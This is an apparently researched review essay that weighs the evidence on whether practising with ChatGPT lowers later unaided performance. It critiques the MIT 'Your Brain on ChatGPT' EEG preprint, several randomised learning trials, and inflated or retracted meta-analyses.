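The difference in the first session is far too large to be due to chance, but the participants didn't know then that the question was coming. By the second session they all did, as Kosmyna and colleagues point out, and most of the ChatGPT users could quote a sentence although they were still using ChatGPT. A warning helped the heaviest offloaders in the picture-copying experiment in much the same way. By the third session, the gap between 12 and 16 could easily be due to chance (an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.23).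 Kosmyna and colleagues nevertheless describe correct quoting in the ChatGPT group as "universally low".

The simplest explanation for the first result is that many participants had not composed the sentences in their essays. Kosmyna and colleagues report that, under time pressure, most people in the ChatGPT and search groups focused on reusing what their tool gave them. *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints* reasonably argues that having a chatbot generate an essay is a different task from writing one. Search users, who also had outside help, could quote about as well as people with no tool.

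Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) add in *Commentary on Kosmyna* that ChatGPT's sentences may have been more complex and so harder to repeat. One participant complained that long sentences were hard to memorise. Stanković and colleagues also doubt that reciting one sentence is a good test of learning. The interviewers also asked participants to summarise their main arguments, which would have been a better test of understanding, but the original paper does not report how well they did.

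The researchers also asked whether people felt the essay was their own. After the first session, 16 people in the no-tool group claimed full ownership, compared with nine ChatGPT users and six search users. By the third session, the numbers were 18, 12 and 17. Stanković and colleagues note that these answers may be accurate. Someone who credits ChatGPT with half of an essay may be right.

Two English teachers graded the essays without knowing that there were different groups. They called some essays "soulless" and recognised the style of AI in them, but praised their nearly perfect language and structure. They gave these essays lower marks for content and uniqueness and higher marks for language, structure and accuracy. These mixed marks are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the ChatGPT group did worse than the no-tool group at every level, including scoring.

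### Small groups and thousands of tests

Under the 16/d² rule, comparing two groups of 18 gives 80% power only if the true effect size (d) is at least √(16/18), or about 0.94. For the two groups of nine in the fourth session, d must be at least 1.33. Effects that large are rare in this field, so the study probably missed real differences and exaggerated those it found.

Stanković and colleagues calculated that a study of this kind needs about 159 people to detect a medium effect with 95% power, a stricter standard than the usual 80%. At 80%, the same calculation gives about 100 people, still nearly twice as many as the study had. They also point out that some analyses of individual essay topics rest on only two to four essays per group.

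The number of comparisons is a further problem. Each of the 32 electrodes can influence 31 others, which makes 992 possible connections. (The paper's figure of 1,024 includes each electrode paired with itself.) If ChatGPT had no effect, about 5% of these, or 50, would still pass the usual test of significance. The paper covers ten bands and sub-bands and compares three pairs of groups, which makes nearly 30,000 tests and would produce some 1,500 false positives. Neighbouring electrodes pick up similar signals, so the false positives would tend to occur in clusters and could look like brain networks.

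The standard remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results reported as significant. Kosmyna and colleagues say they did this "when multiple comparisons were involved". Stanković and colleagues object that this doesn't specify which tests were corrected or what rate was allowed. Kosmyna's team also reports running each analysis of variance up to 1,000 times, but doesn't explain how they chose the connections. They may have tested all 992, but they attribute the number of runs to the complexity and volume of the data. The paper often omits the F statistics that would let readers check the results.

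The comparison between the search and no-tool groups shows how much this matters. In the theta band, 26 connections differed significantly, many with p-values between 0.01 and 0.03. If those values are uncorrected, 26 is fewer than the 50 significant connections that chance would produce, and the usual correction would keep a p-value of 0.01 only if about 200 connections were significant. If the values are already corrected, the evidence is fairly good. "Your Brain on ChatGPT" implies that they are, but a reader can't confirm it.

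The contrast between ChatGPT and no tool is more convincing, because 121 differences in the alpha band is well above 50 even without any correction. Brain activity probably did differ while people were writing, which is not very surprising because the groups were doing such different things. The claim that ChatGPT users have weaker connectivity while they write is *preliminary*, because it rests on one small study.

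### Gaps and contradictions

Stanković and colleagues list several places where the paper is incomplete or inconsistent. The paper gives "to ensure data distribution" as the reason for leaving out the 55th participant, but doesn't explain how the researchers chose whom to omit. One graph includes people who switched from no tool to a search engine, although the study had no such group. The conclusion describes the no-tool group as more satisfied with its essays, but after the first session 15 people in that group were fully satisfied, compared with 17 ChatGPT users and all 18 search users. Some interview answers are also missing. The first-session answers about ownership, for instance, add up to 15 people in the ChatGPT group and 13 in the search group.

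The account of the EEG results contains other errors. Kosmyna and colleagues write that no theta connection was stronger in the ChatGPT group, shortly after reporting 29 that were. They cite one alpha connection as an example of stronger connectivity without a tool, but the printed values are 0.02 for the no-tool group and 0.1 for the ChatGPT group. The filter settings they describe would have removed every frequency they analysed, so they must have swapped the two settings in the text. Each error may be a harmless slip, but together they make it risky to rely on any single number in the paper.

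Kosmyna and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to the comment or a corrected version of the paper. The comment is itself a preprint, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still cited it as a preprint in November 2026.

### Did a debt accumulate?

The fourth session could not show a lasting effect because it had no comparison group writing unaided. Everyone who returned from the no-tool group used ChatGPT in that session. Kosmyna and colleagues instead compared the former ChatGPT users' fourth essays with the no-tool group's first three.

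The result does not look much like a debt. In the most common pattern for every band, the former ChatGPT users had stronger connectivity in their first unaided essay than the no-tool group had in its first. Their connectivity was lower only than in that group's later sessions, and not always lower than in both. It was typically above the second session in the beta band and above the third in the theta band. These patterns are based on few connections, between five and 12 in each band.

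By its second and third sessions, the no-tool group had already practised writing unaided. Former ChatGPT users may have fallen short of that level because they lacked this practice. The comparison with the no-tool group's first session is no fairer, since the former ChatGPT users already knew the procedure and were returning to an old topic. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that rewriting an essay may draw on different mental resources from writing about something new.

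The results for people who switched to ChatGPT are even harder to reconcile with the theory. Their alpha connectivity totalled 0.823, compared with 0.547, 0.285 and 0.107 in the ChatGPT group's three sessions, and their connectivity was also higher in the other bands. If ChatGPT itself suppressed connectivity, theirs should have been low too. Kosmyna and colleagues suggest that it may help to write unaided first and bring in AI later. That is possible, but a familiar topic and an unfamiliar tool could have produced the same result.

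The most direct behavioural evidence for a lasting effect is unusable as printed because the results and discussion sections contradict each other. According to the results, seven of the nine former ChatGPT users could quote correctly after writing unaided, compared with only one of the nine people who had switched to ChatGPT. This would mean that quoting depends on the tool someone has just used, and that ChatGPT's effect disappears when people write without it. The numbers are reversed in the discussion, so that only one former ChatGPT user could quote, and this is presented as evidence of lasting harm to memory.

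Stanković and colleagues noticed the reversal but could not say which version was right. The first version fits the earlier sessions better, since people who wrote unaided in those sessions could nearly always quote from their essays. However, the summary of the fourth session in "Your Brain on ChatGPT" also mixes up the original and reassigned groups, so the labels in the results section may be wrong too, and only the interview data could show which version is right.

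One result does suggest a lasting effect. When the researchers showed people the three topics they had written about, all nine from the no-tool group recognised all three, but only three of the nine former ChatGPT users did. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.009. This is one comparison among many, and the groups were tiny, but it fits the earlier evidence that people remember less of what they offload. The result concerns memory for particular essays, not the ability to write or think.

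The phrase "cognitive debt" rests largely on another finding by Kosmyna and colleagues, that former ChatGPT users repeated certain phrases and kept to a narrower set of ideas in their unaided essays. One of the phrases was "before speaking", which appeared in an essay about whether to think before speaking. There were only nine such essays, spread over several topics, and anyone returning to an old topic might reuse old phrases. No group in the study wrote on the same topic twice without help, so we can't tell how much repetition is normal. Kosmyna and colleagues call the finding preliminary and say it needs a larger sample.

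In a proper test, everyone would first write an essay unaided, and researchers would then randomly assign them to practise with or without ChatGPT. At the end, both groups would write unaided on a new topic, and graders would mark these essays without knowing which group each writer was in. To show that the effect lasts, researchers would have to wait before the final essay, and to show that it accumulates, they would have to vary how often people used ChatGPT. Larger trials have included unassisted tests of this kind, but did not record brain activity.

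As a finding of this study, the accumulation of cognitive debt is *not supported*, because the experiment tested something else.

### From preprint to headline

The paper came out as a preprint on 10 June 2025. The project's *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* says peer review had started but was at a very early stage. In August 2026, the MIT Media Lab's page for Kosmyna and colleagues' paper still listed it as a preprint. No peer-reviewed version or direct replication seems to have appeared by December 2026.

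In their FAQ, the researchers tell journalists not to use words such as "brain rot", "harm" or "damage", and on the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website they warn readers to treat all the conclusions as preliminary. The original abstract refers to "a likely decrease in learning skills", but the version on the website is milder and recommends exploring "any potential changes in learning skills".

But some of the alarm came from the researchers, who put "cognitive debt" in the paper's subtitle and cited "skill atrophy" in the text. According to *MIT Study Finds ChatGPT Can Harm Critical Thinking Over Time* (2025), Kosmyna told TIME that she didn't wait for peer review because she feared some policymaker would decide to introduce "GPT kindergarten". She said that "developing brains are at the highest risk," but the study had no participants under 18.

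Chow's report in TIME mentioned the small sample and the lack of peer review, but also said that ChatGPT could harm learning, especially in younger users. The Irish Times' *How AI and social media contribute to 'brain rot'* (2025) also noted the small sample, but its headline used "brain rot", a term the FAQ rejects. Later headlines have been no more restrained. In September, Betts (2026) called the results "horrifying" in *Scientists Scanned ChatGPT Users' Brains In A Groundbreaking Study*. On 2 December, Coirault (2026), in *Cette étude du MIT est accablante*, called the study damning and said that ChatGPT was making us stupid.

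Some writers have attributed to the study findings it did not report. Machajewski (2026), in *Why MIT's Brain Scans Should Change How You Grade*, claims that ChatGPT users did worse on later cognitive tests and could not recognise their own sentences weeks afterwards, but the researchers gave no such tests. Nguyen, in *New study suggests brain function reduced by LLM use*, writes that AI "is rotting our brains".

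Errors about the study have also spread to research papers. *Prober.ai* (2026) reports that the effect persisted even when participants used ChatGPT as a "thinking partner", a condition the study did not include. *PAUSE* (2026) correctly labels the study a preprint but repeats that ChatGPT had "lingering effects" on unaided writing. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) says that ChatGPT users remained less engaged without the tool and gives the number of participants as 18, but only nine of those 18 had come from the ChatGPT group.

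## Do people do worse without AI after practising with it?

In several randomised trials, people who practised or studied with a chatbot scored lower on a later unassisted test than people who worked without one. In other trials they scored about the same, and at one American college they scored higher, both immediately and a week later. People seem most likely to do worse when the chatbot can give them the answers they are supposed to practise finding. Most of the main trials were much larger than the EEG study, and all compared the two groups' unaided work directly.

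### Maths lessons with two kinds of chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a preregistered trial in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The main analysis covers 839 students in three grades, who had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic from the maths course, students worked on practice problems, and then everyone took an exam without notes or a laptop. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

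The school had placed students in its ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three ways of practising. One group had only notes and a textbook. Another also had a GPT-4 chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a chatbot with hidden instructions from teachers. These instructions included the correct solution and common mistakes, and told the chatbot to give hints without revealing the answer.

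| Way of practising | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 65% | 32% |

The scores for the chatbot groups combine the control group's averages with the adjusted differences in the team's working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The chatbot that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores.

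The evidence for some loss is good, but the loss was small. The 17% is relative to a low average and amounts to 5.4 marks out of 100 (d of about 0.19), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10 marks. The loss was 3.5 marks, or 11%, in a simpler, preregistered comparison, and between 4 and 7 marks in other versions of the analysis.

The result for the hint-giving chatbot is also fairly precise, with a confidence interval from about 3 marks worse than the control group to 2 marks better. So although students who used it had scored more than twice as much as the control group in practice, they did little or no better in the exam.

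Students might have picked up faulty methods from GPT-4, which was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times. But when the chatbot tended to reason wrongly about a practice problem, students did not do detectably worse on the matching exam problem. Students most often began by pasting in the question or asking for the answer. Bastani and colleagues reasonably conclude that many students copied the solution without trying to follow it.

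Students misjudged the effects of practising with AI. After the exam, those who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had done worse or learned less than the control group, and those who had used the hint-giving chatbot thought they had done better. These ratings were at least about work done without AI, though the students did not predict their scores beforehand.

### About ten minutes of help

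*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in adults after a much shorter time. The study recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments and analysed the results of 1,058.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. For the first 12 problems, the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone did the last three problems alone. On those three, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

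This comparison has a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues wanted to include only people who could do basic fractions, so they removed anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with AI could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. The researchers removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%). These counts include people who failed an attention check.

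A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose everyone they removed would have solved none of the last three problems, which is not far-fetched for people who could barely do the easier ones. Putting them back gives these averages:

Control group: 120 × 0.74 / 163 ≈ 0.54

AI group: 185 × 0.57 / 191 ≈ 0.55

The whole difference disappears. The true effect is probably not zero, since some of these people would have solved a problem or two, but we can't tell how large it is from the first experiment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and designed the second experiment to avoid it.

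That experiment began with three easy problems that everyone did unaided, and the researchers removed people who solved none of them. This test could not favour either group because it came before anyone had AI. Again counting people who failed attention checks, the researchers removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group, leaving 585 of 667 people. The AI group then solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77% (d = 0.20). The gap was similar among people who had solved all three easy problems (78% against 85%), although the participant counts reported for this check don't quite add up.

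In the first experiment, only the AI group saw a sidebar vanish, which could have been distracting in itself. The second experiment also dealt with this problem, by giving the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the three easy problems and removing it at the same moment. The screens were then comparable, but the groups still didn't lose the same thing, because most people would miss an AI that gives them every answer more than a panel of examples they have already seen.

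In the third experiment, 201 people answered SAT-style reading questions, and the control group had a sidebar of test-taking tips. Among the 168 people included in the analysis, the AI group got 76% of the final questions right and the control group got 89% (d = 0.42). Removing the two lowest scorers in the AI group, to make the groups equal in size, hardly changed the result.

Together, the experiments support the finding on scores. The second is close to a direct replication of the first, with better controls and an effect less than half as large. The third is a conceptual replication. The average d for the second and third, weighted by sample size, is about 0.25. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) gives −0.42 as the result "across trials totaling 1,222 participants", but that figure comes from the reading experiment alone.

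The finding that people give up more easily is less secure. The AI group skipped more problems in the first and third experiments. In the second and largest experiment, the difference (10% against 7%) was not significant, though the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the first one's. Skipping is also a rough measure of persistence when there is no reward for a right answer or penalty for a wrong one. Someone who skips a fraction problem at the end of an online survey may just want to finish.

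Liu and colleagues report that the harm was concentrated among people who asked the AI for answers. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 89% for those who said they had not used the AI. But people chose how to use the AI, and differences between them must explain at least part of this pattern, even though the groups scored similarly on the three easy problems. The non-users had worked through the same problems as the control group with little or no help, yet the control group solved only 77% of the final problems.

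### Tests a week or more later

These tests came straight after practice, so they can't show whether a loss lasts. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited about 45 days before testing. He randomly assigned 120 business students at a Brazilian university to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence, either with ChatGPT or without any AI, over two weeks. The surprise test had 20 multiple-choice questions. Students who had used ChatGPT averaged 57.5%, compared with 68.5% for the others (d = 0.68).

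Only 85 students took the test, 43 from the ChatGPT group and 42 from the control group. Similar numbers dropped out of each group, but the kinds of students who dropped out may have differed. The small sample makes the size of the effect uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 1.12. Nobody checked whether the control group had avoided AI, although undetected use would probably have made the difference between the groups smaller.

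The ChatGPT group prepared for 3.2 hours on average, against 5.8 for the other group. Barcaui estimates that with equal study time the gap would have been 0.65 points out of 10 instead of 1.10, and still clearly significant. But the adjusted averages have standard errors of 0.24 and 0.23, so the standard error of the difference must be at least √(0.24² + 0.23²), or about 0.33. The adjusted gap is therefore at most about two standard errors, which is on the very edge of significance. Shorter study time could explain much of the original gap.

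Barcaui also concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but he gave no test at the start, and his graph of forgetting sets both groups at 100% on the first day. The ChatGPT group may have learned less and then forgotten at the same rate. It is also unclear how much of the test covered what each student had prepared. According to the paper, each student had one topic but all the students studied the whole set, and the test drew evenly on all the topics. If each student prepared only one topic, most questions were about material they had at most heard in another student's presentation.

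In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in a better-supervised experiment. They brought 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, into computer rooms. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They were randomly assigned either to a group that could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open on the screen, or to one that could use the web but no AI. Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, 204 came back to answer ten new questions and write another essay, this time without help.

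The control group got 56.3% right on the first test, and access to AI added 6.7 percentage points. A week later, the control group got 49.5% right, and students who had had access to AI were still 5.1 points ahead. Both differences equal 0.27 standard deviations. The AI group's second essays were also better in style and relevance, but not significantly better in overall quality. Only about two thirds of the students with access used the ChatGPT account, so the estimated effect on those who did is larger, around 0.4 standard deviations.

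Students with AI access cheated more often during the first test. Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could account for up to about a third of the immediate gain, but it can hardly explain why students knew more a week later. The estimates are also imprecise, with each confidence interval running from just above zero to about half a standard deviation, and a statistically significant result from a study of this size may well exaggerate the true effect.

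Study time may explain much of the conflict between the two trials. At Middlebury, both groups spent about 32 minutes on the task, but those with AI spent less of that time drafting and more reading and searching. In Brazil, students could stop when the presentation was ready, and those with ChatGPT stopped much sooner. Contractor and Reyes note that they measured learning in a fixed time, while many students use AI to save time. Their trial therefore can't show that allowing AI for homework would increase learning.

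They also classified students' chats. Students who had ChatGPT do the work for them wrote better essays at first, but this advantage was gone a week later. They did not score below the control group on the second knowledge test. They were 0.19 standard deviations ahead, which was not significant, while students who used ChatGPT mainly for explanations were 0.29 ahead, which was close to significant. Students chose how to use ChatGPT, as in Liu's experiment, so the comparison between the two groups of users is weak evidence.

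### Programmers, and trials that found no loss

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 professional software developers to learn a new programming library (a collection of ready-made code) with or without an AI assistant. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the AI group scored 17% lower on a later quiz taken without AI (d = 0.74) and did not finish the task significantly faster. Developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, but they had chosen to delegate rather than being assigned to.

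The 17% figure matches the one from Turkey, but the effect was nearly four times as large relative to the spread of scores. The estimate is also much less certain, with about 26 people in each group and a confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The experiment is good evidence that the AI group learned less about that library, but the true difference could be small.

Other trials found no loss. Contractor and Reyes summarise 13 earlier experiments in which students took tests without assistance. In one, Bassner and colleagues gave programming students in Munich a 90-minute exercise with ChatGPT, a specially designed AI tutor or no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but on a supervised test afterwards the ChatGPT group's gain was almost identical to the control group's (a difference of −0.01 standard deviations). The researchers analysed only 275 of the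 452 students they had randomised, so missing participants could have biased this result too. Ba and colleagues also found almost no difference (−0.07) among 77 medical interns after two weeks of teaching with ChatGPT, but most of the interns scored near the maximum, which left little room for a difference in either direction.

Some studies found that people did better after practising with AI. Gan and colleagues had 110 medical students review orthopaedics for a week, and those who used ChatGPT scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an unassisted exam than those who used ordinary internet resources. Kavadella and colleagues found a gain of 0.52 standard deviations among 77 dental students on a short surprise test. In two laboratory experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, students who practised programming with ChatGPT scored 0.25 and 0.42 standard deviations higher, but neither difference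 was significant. Among 69 children and teenagers learning to program, Kazemitabaar and colleagues found almost no difference at first (−0.05) and a marginally significant gain of 0.41 a week later.

AI can improve people's essays without changing how much they learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial of 117 people by Fan and colleagues (2025), in which some had help from ChatGPT. Those people's essays got better marks, but they did not differ from the others in how much knowledge they gained or how well they applied it elsewhere. People can also learn from material a chatbot has written without chatting with it themselves. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, those given maths help written by ChatGPT had a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given no help.

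Contractor and Reyes's list of 13 omits at least one negative result, Barcaui's trial, which seems to meet all their criteria. They write that the only two other studies of retention both found gains. They also excluded trials with workers or general online participants, which rules out those by Liu and by Shen and Tamkin.

The table compares the main trials. A negative d means that people who had used AI did worse on the unassisted test.

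| Trial | People who started | Task | Control group had | When the test came | d | Missing from the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | 839 in all three groups | School maths | Notes and textbook | Same lesson | −0.19 | About 12% absent per session, similar in all groups |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints only | As above | School maths | Notes and textbook | Same lesson | −0.01 | As above |
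| Liu and colleagues, first | 354 | Fractions | No help | At once | −0.45 | 3% with AI, 26% without |
| Liu and colleagues, second | 667 | Fractions | Three worked examples | At once | −0.20 | 12% with AI, 13% without |
| Liu and colleagues, third | 201 | Reading | General tips | At once | −0.42 | 18% with AI, 14% without |
| Barcaui | 120 | Preparing a talk | Web, books and notes | About 45 days | −0.68 | 28% with AI, 30% without |
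| Contractor and Reyes, first test | 211 | Learning a topic and writing an essay | Web without AI | At once | +0.27 | None |
| Contractor and Reyes, second test | 211 | As above | Web without AI | About a week | +0.27 | 5% with AI, 2% without |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | New programming library | No AI | After the task | −0.74 | – |

### Three explanations for a lower score

A lower score after practising with AI could mean that people learned less, because reading a finished solution teaches less than working one out. It could also mean that they learned just as much but made less effort once the help was gone. Or the AI may have had no effect on their minds, and the control group simply got more practice at the skill being tested. This third explanation resembles the first, but it does not imply that using AI harms the skill. A student who spent a maths lesson drawing would also do worse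 in the exam, but because of the missed practice, not because drawing harms the ability to do maths.

Liu and colleagues favour an explanation based partly on effort. They suggest that getting answers in seconds makes unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. The experiments did not test either idea. In each of the three experiments, the extra skipping in the AI group was only about half as large as the gap in correct answers, so giving up can explain at most about half of the gap, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. Lower effort could still have led to more careless mistakes.

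The Turkish trial's results are harder to explain by a drop in effort. The exam counted towards students' grades, so they had a reason to try. Students who had practised with the hint-giving chatbot did no worse on the exam than the control group, even though they had also lost a tool that more than doubled their practice scores. Losing a helpful tool is therefore not enough to lower scores, and how students used it beforehand seems to matter more.

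Extra practice in the control groups is a plausible explanation for most of the losses. In Turkey, the control group worked without AI on problems much like those in the exam. In both of Liu's fraction experiments, one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared during practice. People in the control group had to attempt it or skip it, and saw the solution if they got it wrong, whereas people with AI could copy the answer. At Middlebury, the effect went the other way, perhaps because ChatGPT mostly saved students time on drafting, which the test of topic knowledge did not measure, and left them more time for reading.

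None of these trials is good evidence that people lost an ability. Liu and colleagues report that people who asked for answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final problems than on the three easy ones at the start, but two of the three final problems were harder. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which some could pay for AI help. Average scores rose in every group, by 1.95 points without AI, 1.66 when help was expensive and 1.32 when it was cheap. These results suggest that more help meant less improvement, but the difference between cheap help and none was significant only on a lenient one-sided test (p < 0.10), so it could easily be due to chance.

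To separate the explanations, researchers would need designs that these trials mostly lacked:

- *A group that does something unrelated* while the others practise. If AI users score the same as this group, they have only missed practice. If they score higher, they have learned something from the AI, and if they score lower, using it has done some harm of its own.
- *A later test with pay for correct answers.* The annoyance of losing a tool should fade overnight, and money gives people a reason to try. A gap that survives both is more likely to come from learning.
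- *A new task that nobody practised.* If AI users give up sooner on this as well, the problem is effort. If they do as well as everyone else, it is probably specific to what they failed to learn.
- *Equal unaided practice.* The AI group would go on to solve as many problems alone as the control group had. If they catch up, the AI has cost them practice and nothing more.

Barcaui's trial tested students after a delay, when they had got used to being without ChatGPT, so the shock of losing it can't explain their lower scores. But they had also studied for fewer hours, which might explain them. The Middlebury trial had a delay, rewards for correct answers and nearly equal study time, and it found no loss in performance.

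### Stronger chatbots and longer use

Bastani and Barcaui used GPT-4, Contractor and Reyes used GPT-4o, and Liu and colleagues used GPT-5. The systems of late 2026 are much stronger, so these results may no longer apply.

On simple tasks, people would probably still do worse after practising with a more accurate AI. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the correct solutions in advance, making it about as reliable on fractions as any system could be, and people still did worse afterwards. In Turkey, the chatbot's reasoning errors lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on exam scores. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. Its researchers suggest that the older model could already do most of the tasks in these studies, which makes the result a poor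 guide to harder work.

Stronger systems could push the effect in either direction on harder work. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial still had to do enough themselves that AI saved them no significant time. A system that can write and test a whole program leaves much less for a person to do, so someone who delegates the task may learn almost nothing about the library. But the same system can also explain the code and answer questions about it more accurately. How people use AI would then matter even more than it did in these trials, and no trial described here randomly assigned some people to ask an ordinary chatbot for explanations and others to ask it for finished answers. The trial in Turkey came closest by comparing a hint-giving chatbot with a plain one, but only the hint-giving chatbot had the correct solutions.

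The trials were also short. Liu's sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and Middlebury's learning phase lasted 35 minutes. The Turkish students had four sessions, and the Brazilian students spent only a few hours on the work over two weeks. A small loss per lesson could add up over years if students never practise alone, or it could disappear as soon as they revise for an exam. Multiplying the effect of one session by the number of school days would therefore be guesswork.

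None of these trials directly replicates another team's. They share an idea but differ in the task, the chatbot, the people and the test, so when their results differ it is hard to tell why. Liu's second experiment would be easy to repeat because the paper includes the instructions and all the problems. By the rule given earlier, detecting an effect of 0.20 takes about 400 people per group. Another laboratory would need roughly $3,100 to pay participants, assuming the same $3.40 each and the same share of exclusions as in Liu's experiment.

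The claim that practising with a chatbot that gives answers lowers scores on an unassisted test soon afterwards is *supported but limited*. The Turkish trial and Liu's second experiment were large enough to detect a small effect, but other trials with ordinary chatbots found no loss or a gain. The claim that such practice makes people give up more easily is *preliminary* because it comes from one team, whose largest experiment did not clearly show this effect. The claim that the loss lasts for weeks is also *preliminary* because it rests on 85 students in one trial.

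## Why do many reviews find that ChatGPT improves learning?

Reviews that average the results of many classroom studies usually report that ChatGPT improves learning, often by more than half a standard deviation, although several of the trials described above found losses. These averages are probably too high. In some studies, students could use ChatGPT during the final test. In others, the ChatGPT group got help or feedback that the control group did not. Studies with disappointing results also seem to have gone unpublished. When researchers account for these problems, the gains shrink a great deal but don't always disappear.

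The best-known of these reviews, *The effect of ChatGPT on students' learning performance, learning perception, and higher-order thinking* (Wang and Fan, 2025), combined 51 studies. It reported an effect size of g = 0.867 for learning performance and recommended using ChatGPT broadly at various grade levels. Other researchers cited it more than 500 times, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026). The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, and its notice mentioned only "discrepancies in the meta-analysis", Government Technology reported.

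*Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* lists many mistakes in copying data from the original studies, as well as inconsistent reporting. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) checked the original studies and found that the 51 papers in Wang and Fan's meta-analysis included a duplicate, a retracted study, a study that did not compare a ChatGPT group with a control group, and another meta-analysis.

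Other reviews have reached similar conclusions. Deng and colleagues (2025) averaged 62 studies and found a g of 0.70, but their review also covers 31 of Wang and Fan's 51 papers, so the two are far from independent. *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?*, a preprint by Tang, Wang and colleagues, covers 52 studies and reports an even higher average of 1.193. It does not seem to have been corrected or retracted.

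In mathematics, *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Effectively Enhance Students' Mathematics Learning Outcomes?* (2026) reports a g of 0.534 from 22 studies with 5,232 participants. The review cites Wang and Fan's 0.867 as earlier evidence. It came out three months before the retraction, and the journal's page showed no correction in June 2026. In *LLAMA LIMA*, Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026) criticise a 22-study review with the same cut-off date, evidently this one. They say it included some studies without control groups, contrary to its own rules.

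### How a few large trials get outvoted

A meta-analysis gives more precise studies more weight in its average. In a random-effects model, the kind Tang and colleagues used, each study's weight is

w = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

SE is the standard error of the study's result, and τ² (tau squared) is the variance of the true effects across studies. When τ² is small, large studies dominate the average. In the review by Tang and colleagues, however, τ² is 2.98, which is very large. A study with 20 people per group has an SE² of about 0.1, so its weight is 1/3.08. A study with 400 people per group has an SE² of about 0.005, so its weight is 1/2.985. The second study has 20 times as many people but gets only 3% more weight. A handful of small studies that found very large gains can therefore outweigh a large trial that found a loss.

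Because the effects vary so much, the average is also a poor guide to the effect in a new setting. Tang and colleagues calculate that the true effect there could plausibly lie anywhere between −2.27 and 4.64. If true effects follow a bell curve, about one in four would be negative.

Some of the printed figures also conflict. Tang and colleagues give an average of 1.329 for science, technology, engineering and mathematics and 1.313 for all other subjects, but 1.193 for all subjects together. The overall average should lie between the other two, or very close to them when studies have such similar weights, so at least one of the three figures is probably wrong.

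An "overall" effect sometimes describes only part of the data. In *Generative AI Tools in Higher Education*, Qu, Sherwood and colleagues (2025) analysed 17 studies of college students. After they dropped an unrealistic effect of 14.83, the rest ranged from −0.73 to 4.43. They report overall effects of 1.34 and 0.46 from two analyses, but both numbers are intercepts, which in this kind of model normally describe a single category of study. If so, 1.34 is the effect on simpler skills, such as understanding and applying ideas, and the effect on harder skills, such as evaluating ideas, is only 0.20. Likewise, 0.46 is the effect when students used the tools without guidance, and the effect with guidance is 1.29.

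### Tests with and without the chatbot

The choice of test can reverse the result of a review. Suppose three teams run studies of the same size, and in each study half the students learn with a chatbot and half without. The chatbot group then takes one test with the chatbot and a second, equally hard test without it. The control group takes both tests without a chatbot and averages 60 marks on each. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 marks.

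| Invented study | Chatbot group's marks with the chatbot | Effect | Same students' marks alone | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | +1.0 | 58 | −0.2 |
| B | 66 | +0.6 | 57 | −0.3 |
| C | 68 | +0.8 | 59 | −0.1 |
| Average | 68 | +0.8 | 58 | −0.2 |

A reviewer will report a large benefit of 0.8 using the first test, but a small loss of 0.2 using the second. If studies A and C published only the first test and study B only the second, the average would be 0.5. That looks like a moderate gain in learning, although the chatbot group learned less in all three studies. The plain chatbot in the Turkish trial produced the same pattern.

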